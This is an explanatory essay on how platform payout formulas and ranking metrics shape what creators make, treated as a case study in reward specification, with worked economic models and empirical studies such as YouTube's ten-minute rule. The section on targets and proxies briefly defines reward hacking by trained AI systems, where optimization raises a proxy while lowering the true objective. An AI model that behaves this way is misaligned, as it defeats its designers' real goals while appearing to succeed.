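# What creator payout schemes reveal about reward specification in recommender systems

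## How platforms rank and pay creators

Creator payout schemes are the rules by which online platforms pay people for the videos, posts, music and books they supply. YouTube gives video makers part of its advertising income, while Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, pays authors by the number of pages subscribers read. Platforms cannot directly observe whether a video was worth a viewer's time, so they pay for something they can count, such as views, minutes or replies. Creators tend to change what they make when a platform changes what it counts. Engineers who build recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees, face the same difficulty because they must also choose a number for the system to maximize. The way creators respond to a new payment formula is therefore evidence about how such choices go wrong, and sometimes about how they go right.

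More than five billion people use social media, and they spend over two hours a day on content that other users made, according to *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026). Creators upload about 34 million videos a day to TikTok alone, and advertisers spent more than $200 billion on social media in 2025.

### What a recommender does

A recommender predicts what a user will do with each item, turns the predictions into a score and shows the items that score highest. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the score as *s*(*u*, *i*, *c*), the expected utility of recommending item *i* to user *u* in context *c* (such as the time of day or the device). "Utility" has a narrow meaning here, because users seldom rate anything and the model learns from their clicks, purchases and viewing time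 instead.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most large platforms predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Engagement covers any recorded action, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or a minute of watching. A quick first pass cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model scores those.

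The ranking depends heavily on what the score measures. In an example with invented numbers, a viewer opens a video app and the system has three candidate videos left.

| Candidate | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 40% | 2 | 0.8 minutes |
| Lecture | 10% | 12 | 1.2 minutes |
| Documentary | 5% | 30 | 1.5 minutes |

For the same viewer and videos, a system that ranks by the chance of a click puts the clip on top, while one that ranks by expected watch time, which Narayanan gives as YouTube's main quantity, puts the documentary on top and the clip last. The two systems differ only in their ranking objective, the quantity that a recommender maximizes when it chooses what to show. Platforms that count several kinds of action, such as X, use a weighted sum of them.

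Platforms rank by engagement, though they presumably care more about income and about whether users are still there next year. Narayanan's explanation is that a company can't tell how showing one video to one person affected those larger goals, whereas it sees the click or swipe within seconds. YouTube states two goals for its recommender, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction, and another YouTube help page lists satisfaction surveys among the signals in use. But surveys are scarce compared with viewing records. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed watches, rather than on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches.

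### Reach and money

Platforms give creators money and reach, the number of people to whom the recommender shows their work. The two are hard to separate because creators sell their reach. Chen and colleagues cite a projection by the research firm EMARKETER that US social media creators will earn 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate marketing (commissions on products they link to). A change in ranking can therefore affect more of a creator's income than a change in the payout formula, the rule that turns measured quantities into a payment. In 2022 the personal-finance creator Vivian Tu, who had 2 million TikTok followers, said that TikTok's Creator Fund provided less than 1% of her earnings, according to Fortune's *YouTube is trying to dethrone TikTok by paying creators for Shorts videos*.

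Platforms usually base both ranking and pay on engagement, but they can use a different measure for each. A platform can rank by watch time and pay by the view, so creators have to consider both.

The most familiar payout is a share of the revenue from ads shown on a creator's own videos. YouTube pays 55% of net advertising revenue on long videos to every creator who accepts its standard terms. *The Creator Economy* (Bhargava, 2021) treats a single rate as the norm on such platforms and explains that setting individual rates would require negotiating with thousands of people. Under this formula, one channel's success does not directly reduce another's earnings, although the two still compete for the same viewers.

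With a fixed pool, the platform instead sets aside a sum and divides it among creators by their share of some measure, so a larger share for one creator leaves less for the others. YouTube uses a pool for Shorts, its short vertical videos, because the advertisements there play between videos rather than on a particular one. In YouTube's worked example for one country in one month, advertisements bring in £100,000 and Shorts get 100 million views. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, and half the revenue on those goes towards music licensing, which leaves £90,000. A creator with 1 million views has 1% of the total, so YouTube allocates them £900, of which they keep 45%, or £405.

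If other creators produce more and total views rise to 200 million, while advertising spending and the proportion of music stay the same, the creator's payment falls to £202.50. This happens even though the creator still has 1 million views and their videos are no worse. The pool changes from month to month with advertising, but it is fixed within each month, so creators can increase their part of it only by raising their share of total views.

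Bonuses pay creators for reaching a goal. Suppose a platform offers $500 to anyone who gets 1 million views in a month. The bonus pays nothing for falling short of 1 million views and nothing extra for exceeding it. A creator with 950,000 views on the 28th has a strong reason to post whatever will draw 50,000 more, while the bonus gives a creator with 200,000 little reason to post for the rest of the month.

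Like bonuses, entry thresholds create a sharp cutoff, but creators who reach them qualify for continuing payments. YouTube requires new channels to have 1,000 subscribers and a minimum number of watch hours or Shorts views before it shares any advertising income. From 1 February 2027 it will also require 10 million Shorts views over 90 days from anyone who wants a share of the Shorts pool. At the rate in YouTube's own example (£405 per million views), a creator who just meets this requirement would earn about £1,350 a month from Shorts, while one who falls just short would earn nothing from the pool. Thresholds and bonuses both tend to produce bunching, where cases cluster just past the point that triggers the reward.

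### Targets and proxies

The target is what the designer wants, which for a recommender might be content that viewers would value on reflection. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the designer rewards instead, such as watch time. Reward specification is the choice of proxy that an optimizing system is trained, or paid, to increase.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI training goes astray, gives a usable test for a badly chosen proxy. The reward is misspecified whenever the proxy, *r̃*, fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective, *r*\*. Suppose a four-minute tutorial shows how to fix a dripping tap, and an eleven-minute version holds back the same fix until the end. If people watch three and a half minutes of the short one and eight of the long one, watch time ranks the long one higher, though most people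 with a dripping tap would prefer the short one.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides some direct evidence of such a gap. It compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences and finds that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. Stated preferences are also only a proxy for what users would value on reflection, but the mismatch is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement simply reveals what people want.

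A misordered reward does little damage until someone seeks high scores by making the eleven-minute version. Goodhart's law describes this problem. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in 1975 about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original wording, which holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now use the name more broadly to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone rewards it. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. For example, long viewing may have been a reliable sign of interest when nobody earned anything by it.

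Metric gaming occurs when people raise a rewarded measure in ways that do not serve the target. When a trained AI system does this, researchers call it reward hacking. Wang and colleagues reserve that term for cases where optimization raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, a condition that is also useful when considering human creators. If a new formula leads creators to upload more or longer content, that change in what they make is a supply response. Whether it is also gaming depends on what happened to the target, and many datasets contain no measure of that.

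### Two linked optimizers

The recommender learns what users respond to, and creators learn what the recommender and the payout formula reward. De Pasquale and colleagues model users, recommender and creators as one coupled system, in which each party's output becomes another's input. Because creators adapt, the recommender affects which videos get made as well as which get shown. In the tap example, viewers sit through the long tutorial, the logs record eight minutes, and the model scores long tutorials higher. Creators notice that their longer videos reach more viewers, so they make the next ones longer. Short tutorials eventually become scarce, and the model retrains on a catalogue that its own earlier scores helped to produce.

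Creators have much worse information than the recommender, which has billions of records, while a creator has a few dozen videos and very noisy results. Narayanan reports that an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as many on YouTube. A creator who changes the thumbnail and sees views triple has therefore learned almost nothing. One sensible response is to make more videos of lower quality in the hope that one becomes popular. Another is to rely on folklore. Creators then respond to the reward they think they face, which may not be the one the platform set. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators believe that recommenders favour provocative material and adjust their work to suit, and some suspect that even toxic comments help.

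How platforms pay creators is easier to study than how they rank posts, because platforms publish at least the outline of their payout formulas. When YouTube announced the 45% revenue share for Shorts in 2022, the creator Jarius Joseph told Fortune that when a platform offers more, "you're going to lean into that platform."

YouTube advises creators to focus on what their audience likes rather than what the algorithm favors. This is good advice when engagement tracks what viewers value, but when it doesn't, creators who follow their audience's clicks are still following the algorithm.

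### Estimating what a rule change did

Suppose a platform begins to pay for long videos and creators then upload more of them. Better cameras, a new season or a rival's collapse could each explain the increase. To separate the effect of pay from other causes, researchers look for a natural experiment, a real-world change that affects some people and not comparable others, and then use one of three methods to estimate the size of the effect.

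Difference-in-differences compares two changes over time. Suppose a platform starts paying creators in Germany but not in Austria. German creators go from four long videos a month to seven, while Austrian creators go from four to five. The Austrian increase is used to estimate how much German output would have risen without the payments, so the estimated effect is two extra videos a month rather than three. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the payments began.

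A threshold allows a regression discontinuity. Creators with 9.9 million views and creators with 10.1 million are probably much alike, except that only the latter get paid. If those just above the line upload twelve videos the next month and those just below upload nine, the payment plausibly accounts for the three. The estimate applies to creators near the line and says little about anyone far from it. It also fails if creators can push themselves over, because the group just above then contains the ones who tried hardest. Bunching is the warning sign. (It is also a finding in its own right, since it means that creators were aiming at the number.)

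Researchers can estimate a reward's effect with an instrumental variable, a nearly random factor that changes who gets the reward. For example, a platform might invite creators into a payment programme according to the last digit of their account number. If 60% of invited creators join and 20% of the others join without an invitation, the invitation raises membership by 40 percentage points. If the invited group uploads an average of eleven videos a month and the other group ten, the invitation raises uploads by one video per creator. Joining therefore raises monthly uploads by an average of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 videos, among creators whom the invitation persuaded to join. This calculation requires that the invitation affect uploads only through joining. If a flattering invitation email leads creators to post more whether or not they join, the estimate is too high.

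The ideal rule change for studying how creators respond to payouts would alter one thing, without warning, for some creators and not for others like them. YouTube's next change is far from that. In *New Opportunities to Earn and Changes to the YouTube Partner Program*, YouTube (2026) announced on 11 August that new terms would take effect on 1 February 2027. On that date, YouTube will introduce the Shorts floor, raise its entry requirements, and begin direct payments for some narrowly targeted Shorts advertisements. PPC Land's *New YouTube creators face 8,000-hour bar for ad revenue from February 2027* describes the higher requirements as applying only to channels not yet admitted, while Search Engine Journal reports a new activity test for existing members. YouTube is also expanding a cheaper subscription and promising new bonuses. If creators make fewer Shorts in spring 2027, it will be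 difficult to tell which of these changes was responsible.

The notice period has given creators almost six months to apply under the old rules or build up Shorts views before the floor takes effect. A researcher who uses January as the "before" period will be measuring creators who have already reacted.

Creators who leave can also distort estimates of how pay affects output. Suppose five channels post two videos a month and five post ten, for an average of six. If a pay cut drives out the five smaller channels, the average among those that remain is ten. A careless analyst would report that the cut made creators more productive, even though no channel had raised its output. To avoid this error, the data must include the creators who left and count their output as zero, which requires records that cover them.

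Finding an unaffected comparison group can also be hard. When creators are paid from a fixed pool, anything that raises some creators' views lowers everyone else's payments, including the comparison group's. Comparing YouTube with TikTok may not solve this, because professional creators tend to post versions of the same video on every platform, and a better offer from one can change what they make for the others.

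## What theory predicts when creators are rewarded by a measure

Payout changes rarely come with a clean comparison group, so it helps to know beforehand which responses theory predicts from a formula. Economists and management scholars studied such responses long before platforms paid creators by the view. Their central argument can be made with just one worker who divides the day between two tasks.

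### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 management article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Complaints were real signs of error, but they caught only underpayments, because policyholders who received too much often kept quiet. New employees soon learned "When in doubt, pay it out!" as an informal rule.

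Kerr offers four reasons why such systems are common. Managers like simple numerical standards, which can work in highly predictable jobs but tend to displace the real goal in others. Some parts of a job are easier to see than others, as a basketball player's points are easier to see than good passes. Concern for fairness sometimes rules out a more effective incentive. Finally, the organization is sometimes getting what it wanted all along, despite what it says in public. For example, a company that sells advertising may say it wants satisfied viewers but be content with long viewing, so padded videos don't by themselves prove that its formula failed.

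Kerr's evidence is a collection of anecdotes, some of them weaker than they look. In one Florida county, psychiatrists earned $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging them competent, and 570 of 598 proceedings in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fee may have swayed the experts, or people may have brought proceedings mostly when the case was clear. Comparing the county with a similar one that paid a flat fee would help show whether the fee mattered. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute the word "folly", arguing that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals and may need to reward one while hoping for the other. On that view, a platform that needs a full catalogue as well as good videos might pay for volume deliberately.

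Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into a formal theory that helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for output. The older explanation was risk, since pay that depends on output also depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that pay affects how workers divide their effort between tasks. If an employer can measure only one of two tasks, paying more for output on that task draws time away from the other. When that loss is large enough, a fixed wage is better even if the output measure is accurate and workers respond strongly to pay, because a strong response also takes more time from the unmeasured task.

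### A creator with two kinds of effort

The same logic fits a single creator who chooses how much quality, *q*, and bait, *c*, to put into a video. Bait is anything that raises engagement without serving the viewer, such as a misleading title or an answer held back until the end. The platform observes only a combined measure, *q* + *kc*, where *k* is the effect of each unit of bait on the measure, and pays *b* per unit of the measure. The value to viewers is *q* − *dc*, where *d* is the harm from each unit of bait. The creator's effort is *q*²/2 + *c*²/(2*s*), so each further unit of quality or bait is harder to produce than the last, and a larger *s* makes bait easier to produce.

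The creator's profit is

*b*(*q* + *kc*) − *q*²/2 − *c*²/(2*s*).

A creator adds quality until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That unit earns *b* and costs *q*, so the creator stops at *q* = *b*. The same rule applies to bait, where the next unit earns *bk* and costs *c*/*s*, so *c* = *skb*. The value to viewers is then *b* − *d*(*skb*), or *b*(1 − *skd*).

If *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, a unit of bait raises the measure as much as a unit of quality, and does half as much harm as a unit of quality does good.

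| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| Bait | *b* | 2*b* | 4*b* |
| Measure | 2*b* | 3*b* | 5*b* |
| Value to viewers | +0.5*b* | 0 | −*b* |
| Creator's profit | *b*² | 1.5*b*² | 2.5*b*² |

The formula and the viewers are the same in all three columns. Only the effort needed to make bait differs, perhaps because software has begun to write the titles. The formula benefits viewers at *s* = 1 and harms them at *s* = 4, yet the platform sees an improvement because the measure rises from 2*b* to 5*b*. Raising pay by one unit of *b* adds half a unit of value at *s* = 1 but removes a full unit at *s* = 4. A study that found good effects from higher pay ten years ago may therefore be a poor guide once creators have new tools.

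The best rate of pay depends on *s* too. If the designer counts value to viewers minus the cost of the creator's effort, the best rate is

*b* = (1 − *skd*)/(1 + *sk*²).

When bait is impossible (*s* = 0), this gives a rate of 1. At *s* = 1 it falls to 0.25, and at *s* = 2 it reaches zero. Beyond that, any positive rate does harm. This is the fixed wage of Holmstrom and Milgrom in miniature, because the measure contains no noise, the creator responds eagerly, and the designer still does best not to pay by it. (With no pay, this imaginary creator makes nothing at all. Real people also make videos for pleasure, or to be known.)

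The economist George Baker called a measure like this distorted, and distinguished distortion from noise. A noisy measure, such as the views on one video, varies for reasons the creator can't control, and averaging over many videos reduces the noise. More data doesn't reduce distortion, because the problem is how the creator's efforts to raise the measure affect value. Baker expressed distortion as the angle between the direction of effort that raises the measure fastest and the direction that raises value fastest. In the example, after an adjustment for the cost of each kind of effort, the angle is about 72 degrees at *s* = 1, 90 degrees at *s* = 2 and 108 degrees at *s* = 4. Pay helps when the angle is below 90 degrees and hurts when it is above. Goodhart's law implies that old data may not reveal this angle.

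An hour spent on thumbnails may well leave a creator with less energy for research, which the example ignores. Adding 0.2*qc* to the cost of effort captures this tradeoff. Making bait easier to produce, by raising *s* from 1 to 4, then lowers quality from 0.83*b* to 0.24*b* and raises bait from 0.83*b* to 3.8*b*.

### When viewers can walk away

The creator in the example has no rivals, and the viewers have no alternative. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) changes both assumptions. In its main case, engagement is quality plus bait. A viewer's utility is α + quality − bait/*t*, where α is the value of content made with no effort and *t* is the viewer's tolerance for bait. A unit of quality costs the creator 1, and a unit of bait costs γ < 1. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item that the viewer would accept. Creators earn 1 if the platform shows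 their work to the viewer, and they bear the cost of production either way.

When creators compete for viewers who can leave, the amount of bait they use depends on the quality they offer. Take *t* = 1 and α = 0, so a viewer accepts a video only if it has at least as much quality as bait. Bait is the cheaper way to raise engagement, so creators add as much as the viewer will accept, which is an amount equal to the quality. A creator with a budget of 1 can produce one unit each of quality and bait if bait is free, but only two-thirds of a unit of each if bait costs half as much as quality. Cheaper bait therefore raises the quality that viewers consume, which seems to contradict the earlier example.

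The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because making bait easier to produce didn't reduce quality in the basic version of the earlier example either. It reduced the value left after subtracting the harm from bait. In the case just worked, viewers get better videos with more bait in them, but their utility is zero whether bait takes no effort or a lot, because creators keep adding bait until its harm cancels out everything that quality contributed.

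Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking metrics, since creators would then waste less effort learning how to game them. This follows from their model, but a rise in "quality consumed" is a weak reason to publish if the platform's aim is the viewer's welfare.

Several of the paper's results hold only for particular kinds of audience.

| Result | Viewers | Other conditions |
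|---|---|---|
| Content with more bait has at least as much quality | Identical | Bait costs something |
| Cheaper bait raises the quality that viewers consume | Identical | The linear formulas above |
| Ranking by engagement leaves viewers worse off than random recommendations | Identical | Content made with no effort already has some value (α > 0) |
| Ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement | Many groups with different tolerance for bait | Two creators and free bait |

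The final row suggests that a platform could lose engagement by ranking for it. When viewers fall into many distinct groups, a creator can realistically aim at only one. If there are *N* groups, the creator can expect to win roughly 1/*N* of the audience and will invest only about that much in quality. Ranking by quality gives every creator a reason to compete for the whole audience. When viewers are all alike, however, the result disappears, and ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. Ranking by quality is also idealized, as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge, because platforms often can't observe quality directly.

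All of these results assume that viewers can judge a video before they watch it, and misleading titles work when that assumption fails. If viewers discover the bait only after watching, creators have less need to match it with quality, and the calculation for an audience that can't leave may better predict what creators do.

Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between bait and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used the apparent anger of a tweet's author as a proxy for bait and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was close to zero (0.004). This is weak evidence for the link because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes and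 quality had no effect.

### Chasing the crowd or finding a niche

Suppose a platform could measure perfectly how well each video suits each viewer. It might still end up with a poor catalogue, according to Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*. They study payment rules with four properties that sound hard to object to:

- Content with no relevance to a viewer earns nothing, while a perfect match without rivals earns something.
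- A better match earns at least as much as a worse one.
- No creator's reward rises because a rival has improved.
- The total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves.

Yao and colleagues call a rule merit-based if it has the first three properties, and monotone if it also has the fourth. Common formulas that reward exposure or engagement have all four.

An example with ten creators and twenty viewers shows the problem. Eleven viewers want football, and the other nine each want a different subject, such as chess. Each creator can cover one subject at no cost, and each viewer watches one video. If the platform pays 1 per viewer and splits it equally among equally good creators, ten football creators share 11 and get 1.1 each. A creator who switched to chess would get 1. Nobody switches, so nine viewers have nothing to watch, although the ten creators could have served all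 twenty.

As the numbers grow, the share of viewers served in this example approaches one half. More generally, Yao and colleagues prove that if viewers look at only the top *K* recommendations, total welfare is at most about *K*/(*K* + 1) of the maximum possible. This means that at least roughly half of the possible welfare is lost when viewers look at only the top item, and at least roughly a sixth when they look at the top five.

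The result depends on a carefully chosen population, in which the largest group has one more viewer than there are creators and the other groups are as small as possible. It also assumes that production is free. With only eight football fans, the ten creators would get 0.8 each under the equal split, and some would move to chess. The theorem shows that a sensible-looking rule can fail badly, but it doesn't show that the rule usually does.

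To fix this, Yao and colleagues propose giving up the fourth property. Under their "backward rewarding mechanism", a creator's pay depends on their own rank and match score and on the scores of those ranked below them. In one simple version, each of the top *K* creators receives the difference between their own score and the score of the creator in place *K* + 1. Suppose *K* = 2 and three creators have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The first gets 0.3, the second 0.1 and the third nothing. If the third improves to 0.65, the first two get 0.25 and 0.05, so total pay falls from 0.4 to 0.3. When creators crowd into a subject that already has enough good videos, everyone's pay there now falls. In the football example, with *K* = 1, two equally good football creators would both earn nothing, and each would earn more by covering a subject that nobody else covers.

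With the right settings, when a creator changes subject in this game, that creator's profit and total welfare change by exactly the same amount, so every profitable move raises welfare. Creators may still get stuck in a stable arrangement, one that no single creator wants to leave, even when a coordinated change would improve welfare. The guarantee is only that the best arrangement is one of the stable ones. Yao and colleagues ran simulations, including some built from film ratings, and report higher welfare than under the usual rules.

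Creators might not like a formula that cuts their pay because someone ranked below them improved. A more fundamental limit is that the mechanism assumes the match score is accurate, and Yao and colleagues leave inaccurate scores as an open question. If the score were *q* + *kc*, the platform would efficiently steer creators towards the wrong goal.

Production costs also affect whether creators converge. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each viewer's tastes and each item's features as vectors, or lists of numbers. The recommender gives each viewer the best-matching item, and a creator's profit is the number of viewers won minus the cost of production. That cost is the magnitude of the item's vector raised to a power β of at least 1, so a higher β makes the cost rise more steeply as the magnitude increases.

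When two viewers have nothing in common, a video that suits one of them to degree 1 costs 1, so two separate videos cost 2. A single video that suits both to degree 1 has length √2 (using ordinary distance) and costs 2^(β/2). That is about 1.4 for β = 1, which is cheaper than two videos, and 4 for β = 4, which is more expensive. The two options cost the same at β = 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that competition has the same threshold, with an outcome in which all creators make the same mixture possible only when β is 2 or less, and creators specializing when it is higher.

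Specialization can also make creators' profits positive, because each creator faces fewer close rivals. When everyone makes the same kind of content, competition drives profit to zero. The analysis assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes exactly. It also assumes that greater effort always benefits viewers, so it leaves out bait, as does the work of Yao and colleagues. It focuses on outcomes in which all creators follow the same random strategy.

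### Money, reach and the cost of entry

Chen and colleagues ask when a platform should reward creators with money and when with reach. Reach uses attention that the platform could have spent on ads. Let *X* be the attention a creator receives, π(*X*) its monetary value to the creator, and *T* a cash payment. The creator's total reward is π(*X*) + *T*. If a unit of attention spent on ads earns the platform *z*, the reward uses the equivalent of *X* + *T*/*z* units of attention. Beyond a creator's natural audience, the platform chooses the mix of reach and cash that minimizes that attention for a given reward.

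Suppose the platform could earn $6 by filling a thousand views with ads. A newcomer might value another thousand views at $10, because they could lead to sponsorship, so the platform can provide a $10 reward at a cost of $6. A star who already reaches most of the audience might value the same views at only $2. A $10 reward for the star would take 5,000 views, worth $30 in ads, so paying $10 in cash is cheaper.

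The same pattern holds in general if extra reach is worth less to creators the more they have. The platform rewards creators below some level of ability only with reach. Above that level, it holds reach constant and adds cash, so any payments go to the most able creators. If the value of extra reach doesn't decline steadily, the best policy can alternate between increasing reach and adding cash as ability rises.

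The model also predicts that a platform will sometimes have a reason to show people videos they don't want, because the extra reach motivates the creator to make better videos for people who do want them. As advertising becomes more profitable, using attention this way becomes more expensive, so the platform should switch to paying creators cash and recommend more accurately. Conversely, rules that limit targeted advertising could make recommendations worse. The model assumes a monopoly platform that can observe quality, so it explains the choice between money and reach better than it explains how creators game a measure.

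How the number of ads is set also affects video quality. Wei, Tian and Jiang (2023), in *Advertising Format and Content Provision on Revenue-Sharing Content Platforms*, model two competing creators who receive a share of ad revenue. When the platform varies the number of ads with a video's quality instead of showing the same number on every video, creators compete less on quality, and both the platform and its viewers are worse off. Letting creators set the number of ads lowers quality further and can leave everyone worse off, including the creators.

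So far the number of creators has been fixed, but in practice anyone can join. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) describes the problem this creates when the pool is fixed. Suppose the pool is 1 and a video of quality *q* costs *q*² to make. Four creators receive 0.25 each on average. To avoid losses, they must keep their average cost at or below 0.25, which limits average quality to 0.5. With a hundred creators, the limit is 0.1. Unless something discourages entry, average quality falls towards zero as more people join.

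Whether anything discourages new creators from joining depends on how the platform divides the pool. The platform can rank creators by quality and attach a prize to each rank. Zhu and colleagues show that if everyone has the same costs, the prizes don't grow as people join and last place pays nothing, a newcomer can't expect a profit while the existing creators carry on as before. (They assume that a perfect video costs more than the whole pool.) The platform can instead pay in proportion to quality. Entry then depends on what it costs the newcomer to produce the first small amount of quality. If the pool is 1 and the existing creators' qualities add up to 4, that first small amount earns at a rate of 0.25 per unit of quality, so anyone who can make very poor content for less than that will join.

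The cost of making something good doesn't affect a creator's decision to join. A careful documentary maker may stay out, while someone with a program that produces barely watchable clips for almost nothing joins. A proportional pool is therefore attractive to producers of AI slop.

If a platform awards prizes by rank and wants to maximize average quality, it should pay everyone except the lowest-ranked creator equally, provided that costs rise at an increasing rate. To get the best single item, it should usually give the whole pool to the winner. Zhu and colleagues also propose charging entry fees and returning some or all of the money to the pool, which they show can raise quality. However, they interpret quality as the chance that a user engages with an item. A fee designed on that basis would discourage people whose work draws little engagement but could still let in bait that draws a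 lot.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) considers AI-generated content that is as good as human work but poorly distributed across subjects. Each creator can make something in their own area at a cost, use an AI tool for free, or do nothing. The tool produces content at random from its own distribution, which doesn't match what viewers want, so some subjects get too much content and others too little.

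In a simple example, viewers and creators are split equally between two subjects, but 80% of the tool's output is on the first. In the model, the engagement from each subject is the share of viewers raised to a power α, times the amount of content raised to 1 − α. With α = 0.5 and everyone using the tool, total engagement is √(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if the content had matched demand. An item on the second subject earns twice as much as one on the first (1.58 against 0.79, before the platform takes its cut). Creators in the second subject will still all use the tool if working by hand costs more than the extra income it brings in.

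Chaimanowong proposes an additional payment that depends on the content and on what else is available. This can make human work on valuable subjects worthwhile again and raise the platform's profit. The platform doesn't need to detect AI, because it pays for scarce content regardless of how it was made. The proposal relies on the strong assumption that people who use AI can't direct it to a particular subject without losing its cost advantage. If they could cheaply generate videos on a scarce subject such as beekeeping, they would collect the extra payment too.

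### Predictions to test

Bunching of videos at a payout threshold is the easiest prediction to check. Suppose a platform allows extra ads only in videos that reach ten minutes, as YouTube once did, and the ads are worth $40 per video. Suppose also that stretching a video costs $10 times the square of the minutes added. A creator whose video would naturally run eight minutes breaks even by adding two minutes, which costs $40. A creator with a seven-minute video would lose money, because adding three minutes costs $90. Videos should therefore pile up at ten minutes, leaving a gap between eight and ten.

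Creators control a video's length exactly but not its views or likes, so thresholds based on audience response should produce weaker bunching. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, measures the incentive from such a threshold by how much a small improvement raises the chance of passing. Suppose a platform shows a new video to 20 people and promotes it if at least 10 engage. A creator who raises the chance of engagement from 45% to 55% raises the chance of promotion from 41% to 75%. The same 10-point improvement from 20% to 30% raises it only from 0.3% to 5%, and from 80% to 90% it makes almost no difference. Effort should therefore increase most among creators near the middle. Nguyen assumes that creators can't manipulate the result, so this prediction doesn't address whether the extra effort goes into quality or bait.

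The multitask argument predicts substitution, in which the rewarded measure rises while things that viewers value but the formula leaves out get worse. Testing this requires a measure of quality that doesn't affect pay, such as a survey or an independent rating. The worked example allows a more specific test, because higher pay should do the most harm where bait is easiest to make. Someone who talks to a camera can add five minutes of padding far more easily than an animator can. If higher pay for watch time damages both kinds of video equally, easy padding is probably not the cause.

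Theory is less settled on whether creators will duplicate each other or spread out. In the football example, they leave a popular subject once it offers each of them less than a niche would, so a sudden influx of creators should increase variety. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, whether creators specialize depends on viewers' tastes and the shape of production costs, not on how many creators there are. An influx that did not change production costs would help show which account fits a given platform better.

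Lower pay or a higher threshold should make some creators leave, and the effect on viewers depends on which ones. In the worked example, a creator's profit is *b*²(1 + *sk*²)/2. Suppose one creator finds bait hard to make (*s* = 1), another finds it easy (*s* = 4), and either could earn 0.9 doing something else. At *b* = 1 they earn 1 and 2.5, so both stay. If the platform cuts *b* to 0.8, they would earn 0.64 and 1.6, so the first one leaves. The remaining creator uses less bait than before, which reduces the harm from that creator's videos from 1 to 0.8. But viewers lose the other creator's videos, which were worth 0.5 to them, so the total value falls from −0.5 to −0.8.

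## Studies of creators who gained a way to earn

The economist Anna Kerkhof used YouTube's ten-minute rule, the one in the bunching example, to check whether videos pile up at a threshold. She also used it to study whether creators who can earn more crowd into popular subjects or move away from them, a question on which theories disagree.

### YouTube's ten-minute rule

YouTube allowed only one advertising break in a video unless it was at least ten minutes long, in which case it could carry any number. Few creators seem to have known this at first, because YouTube's editing page showed the option to add more breaks only for videos already long enough. In November 2015 YouTube launched a new tool that always displayed the option and let creators drag breaks along a timeline. By anecdotal estimates, each break earned a creator $3 to $5 per thousand views, so creators had a financial reason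 to add a second or third.

*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) tracks 15,877 German channels and about 1.35 million videos from January 2013 to January 2017. Before the tool arrived, at least half of each channel's videos were shorter than ten minutes. The main estimates use the 10,599 channels that carried advertising.

Until November 2015, the distribution of video lengths was smooth around ten minutes. Afterwards, videos clustered just above that length, mostly on channels whose videos had already been fairly close to it. Channels without ads didn't start making more videos of ten to fourteen minutes, so a general trend toward longer videos probably doesn't explain the change. Channels about cars, pets and sports moved past ten minutes most readily, while music and comedy channels barely changed. This fits the prediction that padding depends on how easily a format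 can be stretched, since songs have a natural length and jokes become less funny when drawn out.

Kerkhof identified the subjects of videos from the keywords that creators attach to them. For each month and category, she classed the 1% of keywords with the most views as mainstream, along with any video that carried one of them. In science and technology in April 2015, for instance, that 1% accounted for 45% of views.

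Comparing channels that lengthened their videos with channels that didn't could mislead, because creators who care most about money might both lengthen their videos and choose popular subjects. Kerkhof therefore used a channel's earlier median video length as an instrument. A channel whose videos typically ran nine minutes had to add one minute to reach the ten-minute threshold, while a channel at four minutes had to add six. If creators didn't know about the rule, their earlier video lengths didn't reflect a wish for more ads.

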